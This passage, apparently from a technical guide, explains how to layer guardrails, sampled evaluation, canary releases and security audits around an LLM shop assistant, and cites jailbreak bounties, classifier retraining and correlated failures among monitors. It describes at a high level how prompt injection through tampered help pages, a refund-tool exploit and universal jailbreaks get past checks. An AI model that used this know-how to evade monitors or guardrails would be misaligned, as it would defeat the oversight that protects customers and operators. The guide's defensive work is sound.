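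Audits can also be more continuous than the objection assumes. OpenAI says it will run automated red teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use, and it considers a continuing collaboration more valuable than a single test before release. Microsoft's red team likewise prefers repeated rounds of attack and repair to one large exercise. Both companies have large security teams, and neither has published a controlled comparison of repeated and one-time testing. The UK AI Security Institute found new universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, so one round would have been too few, and even several were not enough. How often a smaller team should repeat an audit depends largely on how often its application changes.

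The institute's 2025 work with OpenAI suggests how monitoring can catch attacks that still work after an audit. At the end of the project, its testers could still find universal jailbreaks for the biological safeguards, but they triggered many moderation flags while developing them. An ordinary user who did the same would probably have lost the account before finishing. The shop could therefore count flags by account as well as by message. If one customer triggers 30 blocks in an evening and then none, the customer may have given up or found a way past the guardrails, so somebody should read the rest of that conversation.

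## How do findings in one layer improve the others?

Suppose the shop's testers discover the refund attack that a thief has already used ten times in a month. The team will repair the flaw, but it can also use the discovery to write a guardrail rule, add a regression test (a stored case that the team reruns after each change) and search old logs for the same attack.

### What one audit finding can do

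Before switching on a rule that compares every refund with the policy, the team can run it over last month's logs. Suppose it would have blocked 310 of 30,000 refunds (invented figures, like the shop's others below). Ten of the 310 went to the thief, and staff had approved the other 300 as goodwill gestures. With one query, the team has found the earlier thefts and learned that the rule needs an exception. It can then store the attack and a few of the goodwill refunds as regression tests, to catch any later edit that reopens the flaw or blocks honest customers.

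Prompt injection is harder to search for because it may leave no trace in the order database. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging each retrieved passage's identifier, rank and source, along with a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. The shop could then find every conversation that received a tampered help page, even if the replies looked normal. If it logged only the page's name, it couldn't separate conversations before the tampering from those after it.

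Teams also have to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents they discover late. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a failure of its own, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its past evaluations. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. The office doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. A team that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would no longer have had the ones from April.

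Some attacks break no rule that code can test, so the team has to train a classifier on them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of this approach. Engineers divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts into an older and a newer half, had a language model write variations on the older attacks, and trained a classifier on the result. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it an hour or two, although deployment could add days. But the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both halves also came from the same red-teaming study, and attacks from other people would probably differ more from the training data.

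### Estimating what the guardrail missed

The team can use a guardrail's flags to choose which responses to oversample. But reviewing flagged responses only shows which flags were false alarms, so the team also has to score responses that the guardrail let through to estimate how many it missed.

Suppose the guardrail flags 500 of the day's 100,000 responses. People review 100 of these and find that 40 really break a rule, which suggests about 200 correct flags in all. They also review 2,000 of the 99,500 unflagged responses and find four violations, which suggests about 199 misses. The estimated miss rate is

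199 / (199 + 200) ≈ 50%

This estimate is very uncertain. With four violations found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54 to 510 misses, or a miss rate of 21% to 72%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same problem with a program that scans transcripts of AI agents at work. The researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They had trouble finding the 100 confirmed violations they wanted, and their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity had wide confidence intervals.

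The shop can estimate missed violations somewhat better by oversampling near misses, the unflagged responses with the most suspicious scores. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the 5,000 most suspicious unflagged responses and find 30 violations, then read 1,000 of the other 94,500 and find none. The first result implies that the guardrail misses at least about 100 violations a day. By the rule of three, the second is consistent with up to 284 more. Oversampling near misses therefore gives a good lower limit on missed violations, but a low upper limit requires reading many responses that look harmless.

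Customer complaints can provide another lower limit on the miss rate. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, that each confirmed report of a missed violation is one definite miss, even if the people who report violations are unrepresentative. If the shop's guardrail catches 6,000 violations a month and staff confirm 1,500 others that customers reported, the miss rate is at least 1,500 / 7,500, or 20%. If a tenth of the confirmed reports were mistaken, it would still be at least 18%.

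Successful appeals do the same for wrongful blocks. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, but reverses 47,000 of a million removals, or 4.7%. The platform has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversed removals were actually correct. A low number of complaints would not show that it kept the promise, since most people may not bother to complain.

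What evaluators find in unflagged traffic can also guide the next audit. If most of the problems the guardrails missed are in Portuguese conversations about refunds, the testers should start there.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, are a well-documented example of layers designed to work together. The company couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore added the following parts to the model's own safety training:

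| Part | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Check inputs and outputs, and block dangerous information | During the request |
| Offline classifiers | Look for jailbreaks in stored traffic, with more computing power and no time limit | After delivery |
| Bug bounty | Pays testers $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks | Whenever a tester finds one |
| Threat intelligence | Contractors search forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys | Once attackers share or sell them |
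| Rapid response | Adjusts the classifiers or develops new defences | Often within 1 to 10 days; weeks or months for new defences |

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the offline classifiers are meant to measure how often people get past the real-time classifiers and how often the real-time classifiers block legitimate requests. The offline classifiers can't stop a particular answer, but the jailbreaks they detect become training data for the real-time classifiers, as do those found through the bounty and by the contractors.

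The system covers a very narrow class of misuse, and at first its real-time classifiers dealt only with biological weapons. Anthropic also assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for a few days would do limited harm. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in five to ten. The shop can't rely on this reasoning because a thief needs only one refund, so a ten-day repair would be far too slow.

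Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes how the plan worked out. The company had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. The bounty had grown to as much as $45,000 per jailbreak and attracted more than 100 active testers a month. But Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported privately. It had also "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, which it hadn't found "actionable enough to prioritize".

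This counts against scoring traffic after delivery, at least for rare and severe misuse. The shop's evaluators look for much more common faults, and they can often act on what they find by correcting an order or editing a help page. Anthropic still uses the method too, listing offline monitoring among the cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5 in a 2026 post. The post also proposes a scale for ranking jailbreaks by urgency, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it.

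Finding vulnerabilities is becoming much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system matched or beat the best human bounty entry in all 24 comparisons (eight questions against three generations of classifiers). The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own system, but if the result holds up, the time it takes to fix vulnerabilities, rather than find them, will limit how quickly the safeguards improve.

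None of these exchanges helps where a guardrail isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. A simple precaution is to choose a harmless test message that the guardrail should always block, send it through every route into the application, and raise an alarm if it gets through. Anthropic already sends identical test prompts to its own service and to two outside cloud platforms to check that they block the same content.

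OpenAI's biological safeguards, described in the previous section, follow a broadly similar plan, in which outside testers' reports lead to repairs and retrained classifiers.

### Do layers multiply protection?

Suppose one check misses 10% of bad items and a second misses 20%. If their errors are independent, only 10% × 20% = 2% of bad items pass both. But if the second check misses half of what the first missed, 5% pass. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

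share passing both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the checks' misses. In the example, the square root is 0.12, so a correlation of only 0.25 raises the share from 2% to 5%. The second check is still worthwhile because it halves the number of bad items that get through, but it helps much less than multiplying the miss rates suggests.

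Multiplying miss rates also works only for checks that examine every item. An evaluator that detects 80% of the faults in its sample but samples only 1% of traffic catches 0.8% of the faults that pass the guardrail. If the guardrail misses 10% of all faults, adding this evaluator still leaves about 9.9% uncaught. Sampling is useful because it reveals faults that keep occurring, which the team can then fix.

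Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether guardrails' misses are independent, using 1,119 proposed actions by AI agents, 560 of which a guardrail should have blocked. The 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% of those 560, and one LLM judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2%.

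Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers, while the rules and one judge were worth about 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Three judges from one company were worth 1.2 to 1.3 layers in pairs, and pairing a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with others gave 1.3 to 1.4.

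These results come from fixed test cases, with no attacks adapted to the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could avoid all of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of bad actions in a set about cloud services and other subjects they weren't designed for. The 1.3% figure rests on only seven missed cases, and Yang's formal tests didn't establish independence. Still, the large difference between the two pairs suggests that a team should combine different kinds of checks.

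Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around two small, older models, using attacks that adapted to each defence. They couldn't distinguish the overlap between any two safeguards' failures from the overlap between two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. A guard classifier cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of another kind.

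Adding checks also adds false alarms. Four independent checks that each wrongly flag 0.4% of the shop's responses would together wrongly flag about 1.6%, or 1,600 a day. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the full set of safeguards wrongly refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% predicted by combining each safeguard's separate error rate. A team should therefore test all its checks together, on both bad and harmless requests.

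### One model family in every role

Many teams use the same model family to write replies, check them inline and score them later, because they then need only one contract and one set of tools. This makes shared errors more likely. A model that misreads the returns policy while writing a reply may misread it the same way while checking the reply, since both tasks depend on the same training. A text that misleads the assistant may also mislead the guardrail. If the supplier changes the model family, all three layers can change at once, leaving the team without a stable evaluator to measure the effect.

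Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

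More recent judges have similar problems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a cheap model that picks from a list of permitted answers. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may arise because Jev and the LLM judges differ from the human raters in the same way on how strictly to mark, rather than because they miss the same faults. Sending the cases Jev was unsure about to an LLM judge saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

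Shared errors can also make a team underestimate how many violations the guardrail misses. Suppose the guardrail misses 200 violations a day, and a judge from the same model family overlooks half of them. The team would estimate 100 misses, and the agreement between guardrail and judge on the other 100 would look reassuring. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that methods which assume independent errors break down when models share errors. Checking for contradictions can expose some mistakes, since a model that accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, but it can't expose an error that several models make consistently.

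Yang's results suggest that using another company's model as the judge won't help the shop much by itself. The shop would probably gain more from giving the judge information the assistant lacked, such as the current returns policy, and from having people score some of the unflagged responses. Code that looks up the delivery date in the order database doesn't depend on any model's reading of the conversation.

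### What to build first with little money

A team should build the log first, because it can't score, investigate or reverse what it hasn't recorded. The order of the other layers depends on what the application can do and who can access it. The order below is a judgement based on the kinds of harm, since none of these studies compares teams that built the layers in different orders.

An assistant that writes records needs inline checks first, because stored errors accumulate and spread while the team is still learning about them. The cheapest checks are rules in ordinary code, such as refund limits and tests of who owns an order. Yang's experiment supports starting with rules before paying for several judges. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, he counted the bad actions that an extra check would newly stop. Across the four sets, adding the rules stopped 86 and adding a fourth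 judge stopped 22. When he counted a referral to a human reviewer as a catch, the gap narrowed to 31 against 21. Adding a set of cloud rules lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that the judges had missed. A team should therefore choose its next check by what it adds to the existing ones. A small firm with 50 changes a day may not need a judge, since a person could approve every change in two and a half hours.

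If the assistant only answers questions, the team should start by having people read a random sample of responses, because its main fault is wrong answers, which a guardrail often can't detect from the text. If five of the eight or so bad responses in the shop's daily sample of 200 quoted the same outdated help page, editing that page might prevent around 2,500 bad answers a day. Starting with a sample is unsuitable when a single wrong answer could seriously injure someone, as with drug doses. In that case, the team needs to check answers before anyone reads them or keep the assistant off the subject.

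When hostile strangers can reach the application, the team should first remove permissions the assistant doesn't need and cap refunds, to limit what an attacker could gain. It should then run a short audit of the most valuable tools before paying for a guardrail model, because good scores on public benchmarks don't show whether a guardrail stops attacks on this particular application. Strangers can be a threat even without an account. For example, a recruitment tool with only 20 users inside a company still reads CVs from anyone who applies, so its team should test for prompt injection early.

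The shop's assistant changes orders and is open to the public, so with a small budget, its team should first write the refund and address rules, set a low refund limit, and have someone spend a few days attacking the refund tool. The team can then start reading a small random sample of conversations, and wait to add an LLM judge until there are enough human labels to check it against.

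## How often should each layer run?

There is no standard for how often a team should check an LLM application. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the question, and Rao and colleagues list it among the open ones. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another wondered whether events, dates or both should determine the timing.

Most applications probably need to run tests both after changes and on fixed dates. Rerunning tests after every prompt edit finds faults early, but this only works for changes the team knows about. Providers sometimes update models without notice, and help pages go out of date without anyone touching them, so the team needs scheduled runs to catch the faults that result. The right mix depends on the layer, because a guardrail check may cost a cent and an audit tens of thousands of dollars. The shop's costs and rates below are invented.

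### Guardrails

A guardrail should run on every request that could cause irreversible harm. At the shop, this includes refunds, address changes just before a parcel leaves, and replies that might reveal another customer's details. Checking a random tenth of refunds would leave the rest unprotected, and a thief who was caught once could try again.

For other requests, the team can compare the cost of a check with the harm it prevents. The check is worth running if

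π × s × H > k + (1 − π) × FA × c

where π is the base rate, s the share of bad items the check catches, H the cost of one bad item, k the cost of running the check once, FA the false positive rate and c the cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a check catches 60% of bad items, costs one cent to run and wrongly flags 0.4% of acceptable items. Each false alarm takes a person three minutes, which costs $1 at $20 an hour, so the check and its false alarms together cost about 1.4 cents per item. If 0.2% of address changes are wrong and each mistake costs the shop $50, the check prevents six cents of harm per change and should run on all of them. If 4% of ordinary replies are bad but each costs only 40 cents, the check prevents just under one cent of harm per reply, and the shop should rely on sampling instead.

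The team can also limit an expensive check to riskier items, such as refunds above $20 or requests from accounts opened that week. It should still run the check on a small random sample of the rest. Otherwise it would not find out if its idea of "riskier" was wrong.

A slow check can run after the customer has read the reply, as long as the shop can still reverse the action. The shop can also create a delay, for example by paying refunds an hour after the assistant approves them.

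The harmless test message that shows whether a guardrail is running costs almost nothing to send. If the shop sent one on every route every ten minutes, at most about 700 responses would go unchecked before the alarm went off.

### Sampled-traffic evaluation

For sampling, the detection delay follows from a simple division:

days to detect = responses needed / responses scored per day

The table applies this to the sample sizes calculated earlier for a fault that raises the failure rate of affected requests from 5% to 35%. The shop scores 1,000 responses a day.

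| Fault and where the team looks | Scored responses needed | Days to detect | Extra bad replies by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects 16% of traffic; team compares all traffic | 460 | about half a day | about 2,200 |
| Affects 0.8% of traffic; team compares all traffic | 132,000 | 132 | about 31,700 |
| Affects 0.8% of traffic; team compares only that slice | 25 | about 3 | about 750 |

If the team looks only at the overall rate, the smaller fault does far more total damage. Halving a fault's size halves the daily harm but roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it, so the total harm about doubles.

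The three-day figure in the last row is for a uniform sample. If the shop scored every request in the slice, it would have its 25 responses in about 45 minutes. To do this, the team has to know in advance which slice to watch, as it does when it has just added a server pool or changed a prompt.

These times assume perfect scoring and a baseline the team has already measured. Because the shop's LLM judge makes errors, detecting the first fault would take 1,140 responses, or just over a day. With only the team's 200 daily human labels, it would take 2.3 days.

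The team can also work out how many responses are worth scoring. Let m be the number scored each day, k the cost of scoring one, F the number of faults a year, d the daily harm while a fault lasts and n the number of responses needed to detect it. The yearly cost is 365km for scoring plus Fdn/m for harm during the delay, and it is lowest at

m = √(F × d × n / (365 × k))

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* estimates, based on earlier studies, that LLM judges cost roughly $10 to $50 per 1,000 items, so three cents a response is plausible. With six faults a year, each doing $2,000 of harm a day and needing 1,140 responses to detect, m is about 1,100 responses a day. The shop's 1% sample is close to the best size for faults of this kind. The number of faults and the harm are guesses, but m grows only with the square root of each, so if faults were four times as common, the team would need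 to score only twice as many responses.

### Canary releases

A canary release limits how many customers a bad change can reach while the team looks for problems. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends running the stored tests first, then giving the new version 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours. During that time, the team watches response times, errors and user feedback, and rolls the change back if they get worse. The paper doesn't test this rule of thumb.

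At the shop, a 5% canary would receive 5,000 responses a day. A change that raised the failure rate from 5% to 9.8% would cause 240 extra bad replies a day, instead of the 4,800 it would cause in a full release. But the team might not notice the change, because at the usual 1% sampling rate, the smallest canary in the recommended range yields only 50 scored responses a day and the largest yields 200. Comparing them with an equal number from the old version, the team would usually detect a rise from 5% to about 24% with 50 responses, or to about 13% with 200, but nothing much smaller.

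To detect a rise to 9.8%, the shop needs 460 scored responses from each version, or about one in 11 of the canary's responses in a one-day trial. The canary produces that many in a little over two hours, but waiting the full day is still better because customers ask different things at different hours. Even a 48-hour trial that starts on a Monday misses the weekend.

The fairest test compares the new version with the old one during the same hours. The shop should assign each customer to one version, so that nobody switches partway through a conversation. Replies to the same customer tend to share the same faults, so the team learns less from ten of them than from ten replies to different customers. The team can avoid this problem by scoring one reply per customer.

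*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends that teams set the criteria for stopping a limited release before the release begins. Doing so makes a bad result harder to explain away when everyone wants to launch. It might have given more weight to the testers who had doubts about OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o.

Some faults take longer than two days to appear. If a new prompt makes the assistant store wrong addresses, customers will complain only once their parcels go missing. For changes that affect stored records, the shop could use what Zhou calls a shadow deployment, in which the new version runs alongside the existing process and nobody acts on its output. The new prompt would propose address changes, and ordinary code would compare them with the old version's changes before discarding the new ones. This requires extra model calls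 but puts no parcels at risk.

### Security audits

An audit is too expensive to run every day, and every month without one leaves new flaws open for longer. Let C be the cost of an audit, L the number of new flaws a year, h the yearly harm from one open flaw and T the time between audits in years. If flaws appear at random times and each audit finds all of them, a flaw stays open for T/2 on average. The yearly cost of audits and harm together is

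C/T + LhT/2

and it is lowest at

T = √(2C / (Lh))

With C = $40,000, L = 4 and h = $80,000, T is half a year. The shop would then spend $80,000 a year on audits and lose another $80,000 to open flaws.

Real audits miss things. If each audit finds a given flaw with probability one half, the flaw stays open for half an interval until the first audit and then for one more full interval on average. The yearly cost becomes C/T + 1.5LhT, and the best interval is

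T = √(C / (1.5Lh))

or about 3.5 months. The total rises from $160,000 to about $277,000. At that price, the shop would do equally well paying $120,000 for each audit if it could find testers who missed nothing, so it should consider a more thorough audit before simply scheduling more of the same.

C is the only one of these inputs that is easy to know, because testers quote a price. The shop has to guess L and h. It can base L on the number of new flaws in past audits, but h depends on whether anyone discovers the flaw and how much they take. Two testers working separately can give a rough estimate of the detection probability. If one finds six flaws and the other finds three of those six, the second tester's detection rate is about one half. The true rate is lower if both tend to look in the same places.

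The interval doesn't have to be exact. In the first example, auditing either every three months or once a year would bring the total cost to $200,000, only 25% more than the minimum. The guess for h would have to be wrong by a factor of four to put the interval off by a factor of two.

Slow repairs add the same amount of harm however often the shop runs audits. Cutting the average repair time from four weeks to one would save the shop about $18,500 a year (4 × $80,000 × 3/52) and would probably take less effort than an extra audit.

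### Events that should trigger a run

The formula assumes that flaws appear evenly through the year, but many come with changes. Suppose three of the shop's four yearly flaws come with three large changes, and a $10,000 test before each release catches them. That leaves one flaw a year for the full audit, and the best interval becomes one year. The total yearly cost falls to $110,000: $30,000 for the small tests, $40,000 for the audit and $40,000 for the harm from open flaws.

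Zhou recommends rerunning a fixed set of important cases whenever the model or its provider changes, whenever someone edits the prompts or the way the application ranks documents, and after any major update to the documents. The recommendation draws on published work and on experience with a help assistant in clinical research software, but Zhou doesn't measure how many faults it catches. Applications that can act or that face attackers need a few more triggers:

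| Event | Before release, or on the same day | Over the following days |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Rerun all regression tests, including stored attacks; recheck guardrail thresholds | Canary release; new human labels for the judge |
| Prompt edit | Rerun all regression tests, including those for unrelated tasks | Canary release |
| New tool or document source | Short audit of what the tool can do or who can write to the source | Score extra responses that use it |
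| Newly published class of attack | Try it on a test copy | Search old logs for signs of it |
| Incident | Contain the harm; store the case as a regression test | Score extra responses from the affected slice; audit similar parts of the application |

The full test set should run after every prompt edit, even a small one. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Qwen 2.5 passed 26 of 30 tests on questions about retrieved documents, but only 9 after general-purpose rules were added to the user's prompt. The paper suggests keeping 50 to 200 test cases, few enough to run after every change. A set that small would catch a drop this large but could easily miss a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 8%.

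Canary releases take more planning. If the shop edited its prompt 150 times a year and gave each edit a separate 48-hour trial, the trials would fill 300 days. It would be easier to combine each week's edits into one release and separate them only if something goes wrong.

A check triggered by an event won't run if the team doesn't hear about the event. Rerunning the regression tests weekly would catch some model changes that the provider didn't announce. Somebody on the team also needs to read security news, because a new class of attack doesn't set off the team's own alerts.

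### Intervals in law and industry rules

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, comes closest to the calculated schedule of one audit a year plus tests after changes. WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* reproduces the current wording, which requires an external test at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change. WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed* has the same requirement for internal tests. A company may use its own qualified staff if they are organisationally independent.

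Service providers that keep card data on a separate part of the network have to test more often. They must test that separation every six months and after any change to it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* (2026) reports that the council invited comments on the standard in June and July, so the intervals may change.

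Customers sometimes type card numbers into the shop's chat, which could bring the assistant within the standard's scope. The two testing requirements don't mention prompts, so the shop would have to decide which prompt edits count as significant. It should probably count an edit to the refund instructions but not a friendlier greeting.

American bank regulators don't set an interval for validating models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaces guidance from 2011 that many companies have used as a template. The timing of validation now depends on a model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and practical limits. Models that matter more to the bank warrant closer oversight. The guidance isn't enforceable and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and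 agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly, so a bank can't use it to schedule checks on its chatbot.

One of its suggestions would still suit the shop. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely in the meantime. The shop could likewise cap refunds from a new tool at $10 until testers have tried to abuse it.

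US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use and update their impact assessments "periodically", but the memorandum sets no interval. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* also lists ongoing monitoring and periodic human review among the minimum practices. The fixed deadlines are mostly administrative, such as a yearly inventory of AI uses and a yearly renewal of any exemption. But an agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, which is a stronger incentive than anything in the bank guidance.

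The EU AI Act also does not specify how often to monitor. Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, in proportion to the risk. Each provider writes its own monitoring plan. The original Act required the European Commission to set a detailed template for these plans by February 2, 2026. The amended text on EUR-Lex instead calls for guidance that includes a template, by September 2, 2027. According to the Council of the European Union's text of the amendment (2026), the template will be voluntary so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation.

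The amendment also postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the amendment as in force since July 27, 2026, with a grace period. Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed sections, so a provider should get legal advice before assuming that its monitoring duty starts on the later dates. An assistant that answers questions about parcels probably isn't a high-risk system, but one that screens job applicants usually is.

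### Automated attacks between human audits

One of the NIST workshop participants asked for the "Goldilocks" balance between automated testing and human red teaming. The audit formula can help find it. Suppose an automated attacker can find two of the shop's four yearly flaws, and each run costs $200 in computing and staff time. The best interval between runs is then 18 days. Human auditors only have to find the other two flaws, so the best interval between their audits lengthens from six months to about eight and a half. The total cost is about $121,000 a year, compared with $160,000 for human audits alone.

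Dropping the human audits would cost even less in the first year, about $88,000. But two flaws that only people can find would go undetected each year, and after three years the six open flaws would cost the shop $480,000 a year.

The result depends on the share of flaws that automation can find, and the evidence from developers that use both methods is mixed. Anthropic's automated system succeeded against the best bounty entries, which suggests that automation can take over much of the search for ways past a classifier. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 were less encouraging. Its own automated attack ended with no successes, but outside testers found universal jailbreaks in every round. An automated attacker limited to the chat window would also not have tried the combined attack on ChatGPT Agent.

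These results don't show what share of new flaws an automated attacker finds before people do, but the shop can measure this on its own assistant. After each human audit, the team counts the findings that the automated runs missed. If there are none in two audits in a row, the team can wait longer before the next one. If the automated runs missed most of the findings, they are a poor substitute for human audits, which should stay frequent.

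Zhou warns that fixed sets of attacks become outdated as models and usage change. Human auditors should therefore add the successful attacks from each audit to the automated runs. Otherwise the shop could pass the same tests every 18 days while becoming less secure.

Frequent test attacks are of little use if the team can't keep up with fixes, which even Anthropic has found difficult. If the team takes a month to fix each flaw, an automated run every 18 days will mostly find flaws it already knows about.

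### Money, staff and alert fatigue

Participants in the NIST workshops complained about the cost of thorough monitoring, especially for long agent tasks and human review, and some said it may lead companies to avoid monitoring. Others found it hard to hire qualified experts or train existing staff, and one warned that an organisation without enough expertise could have "blind spots and overconfidence". Rao and colleagues report these opinions but give no budgets.

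*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* estimates that human labeling costs at least $1,000 per 1,000 items. At that price, the shop's 200 human labels a day would cost at least $73,000 a year, while its judge would cost between $3,650 and $18,250 for five times as many scores. The labeling also takes ten hours a day, which is more than one full-time job.

If the shop can't afford this, it could collect 200 human labels a week for about $10,400 a year. With a true rate of 4%, the 95% margin on a weekly estimate from human labels alone would widen from 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points, which is probably acceptable while nothing is changing. After a new model version, when the old labels are least trustworthy, the team could return to 200 a day for a week or two.

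Customers also have limited patience, so the shop would do better to ask a small random group for feedback than to ask everyone after every reply. One workshop participant expected people to ignore automatic pop-up surveys, or to answer only when they were unhappy.

For staff, the main danger is frequent false alarms. Suppose the team tests each of the shop's 40 slices every day at the 5% level, with 25 scored responses per slice per day. Even if nothing has changed, it will get about 730 false alarms a year. Investigating them at two hours each would take 1,460 hours, and the engineers would probably stop looking carefully long before the end of the year.

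The team could instead test each slice once a week, on 175 responses, at the 0.1% level. That would produce about two false alarms a year and still usually detect a rise from 5% to about 19% within a slice, but a fault might go unnoticed for a week. That is too long for slices that involve refunds or address changes, so the shop should score more responses from those and test them daily at the same level.
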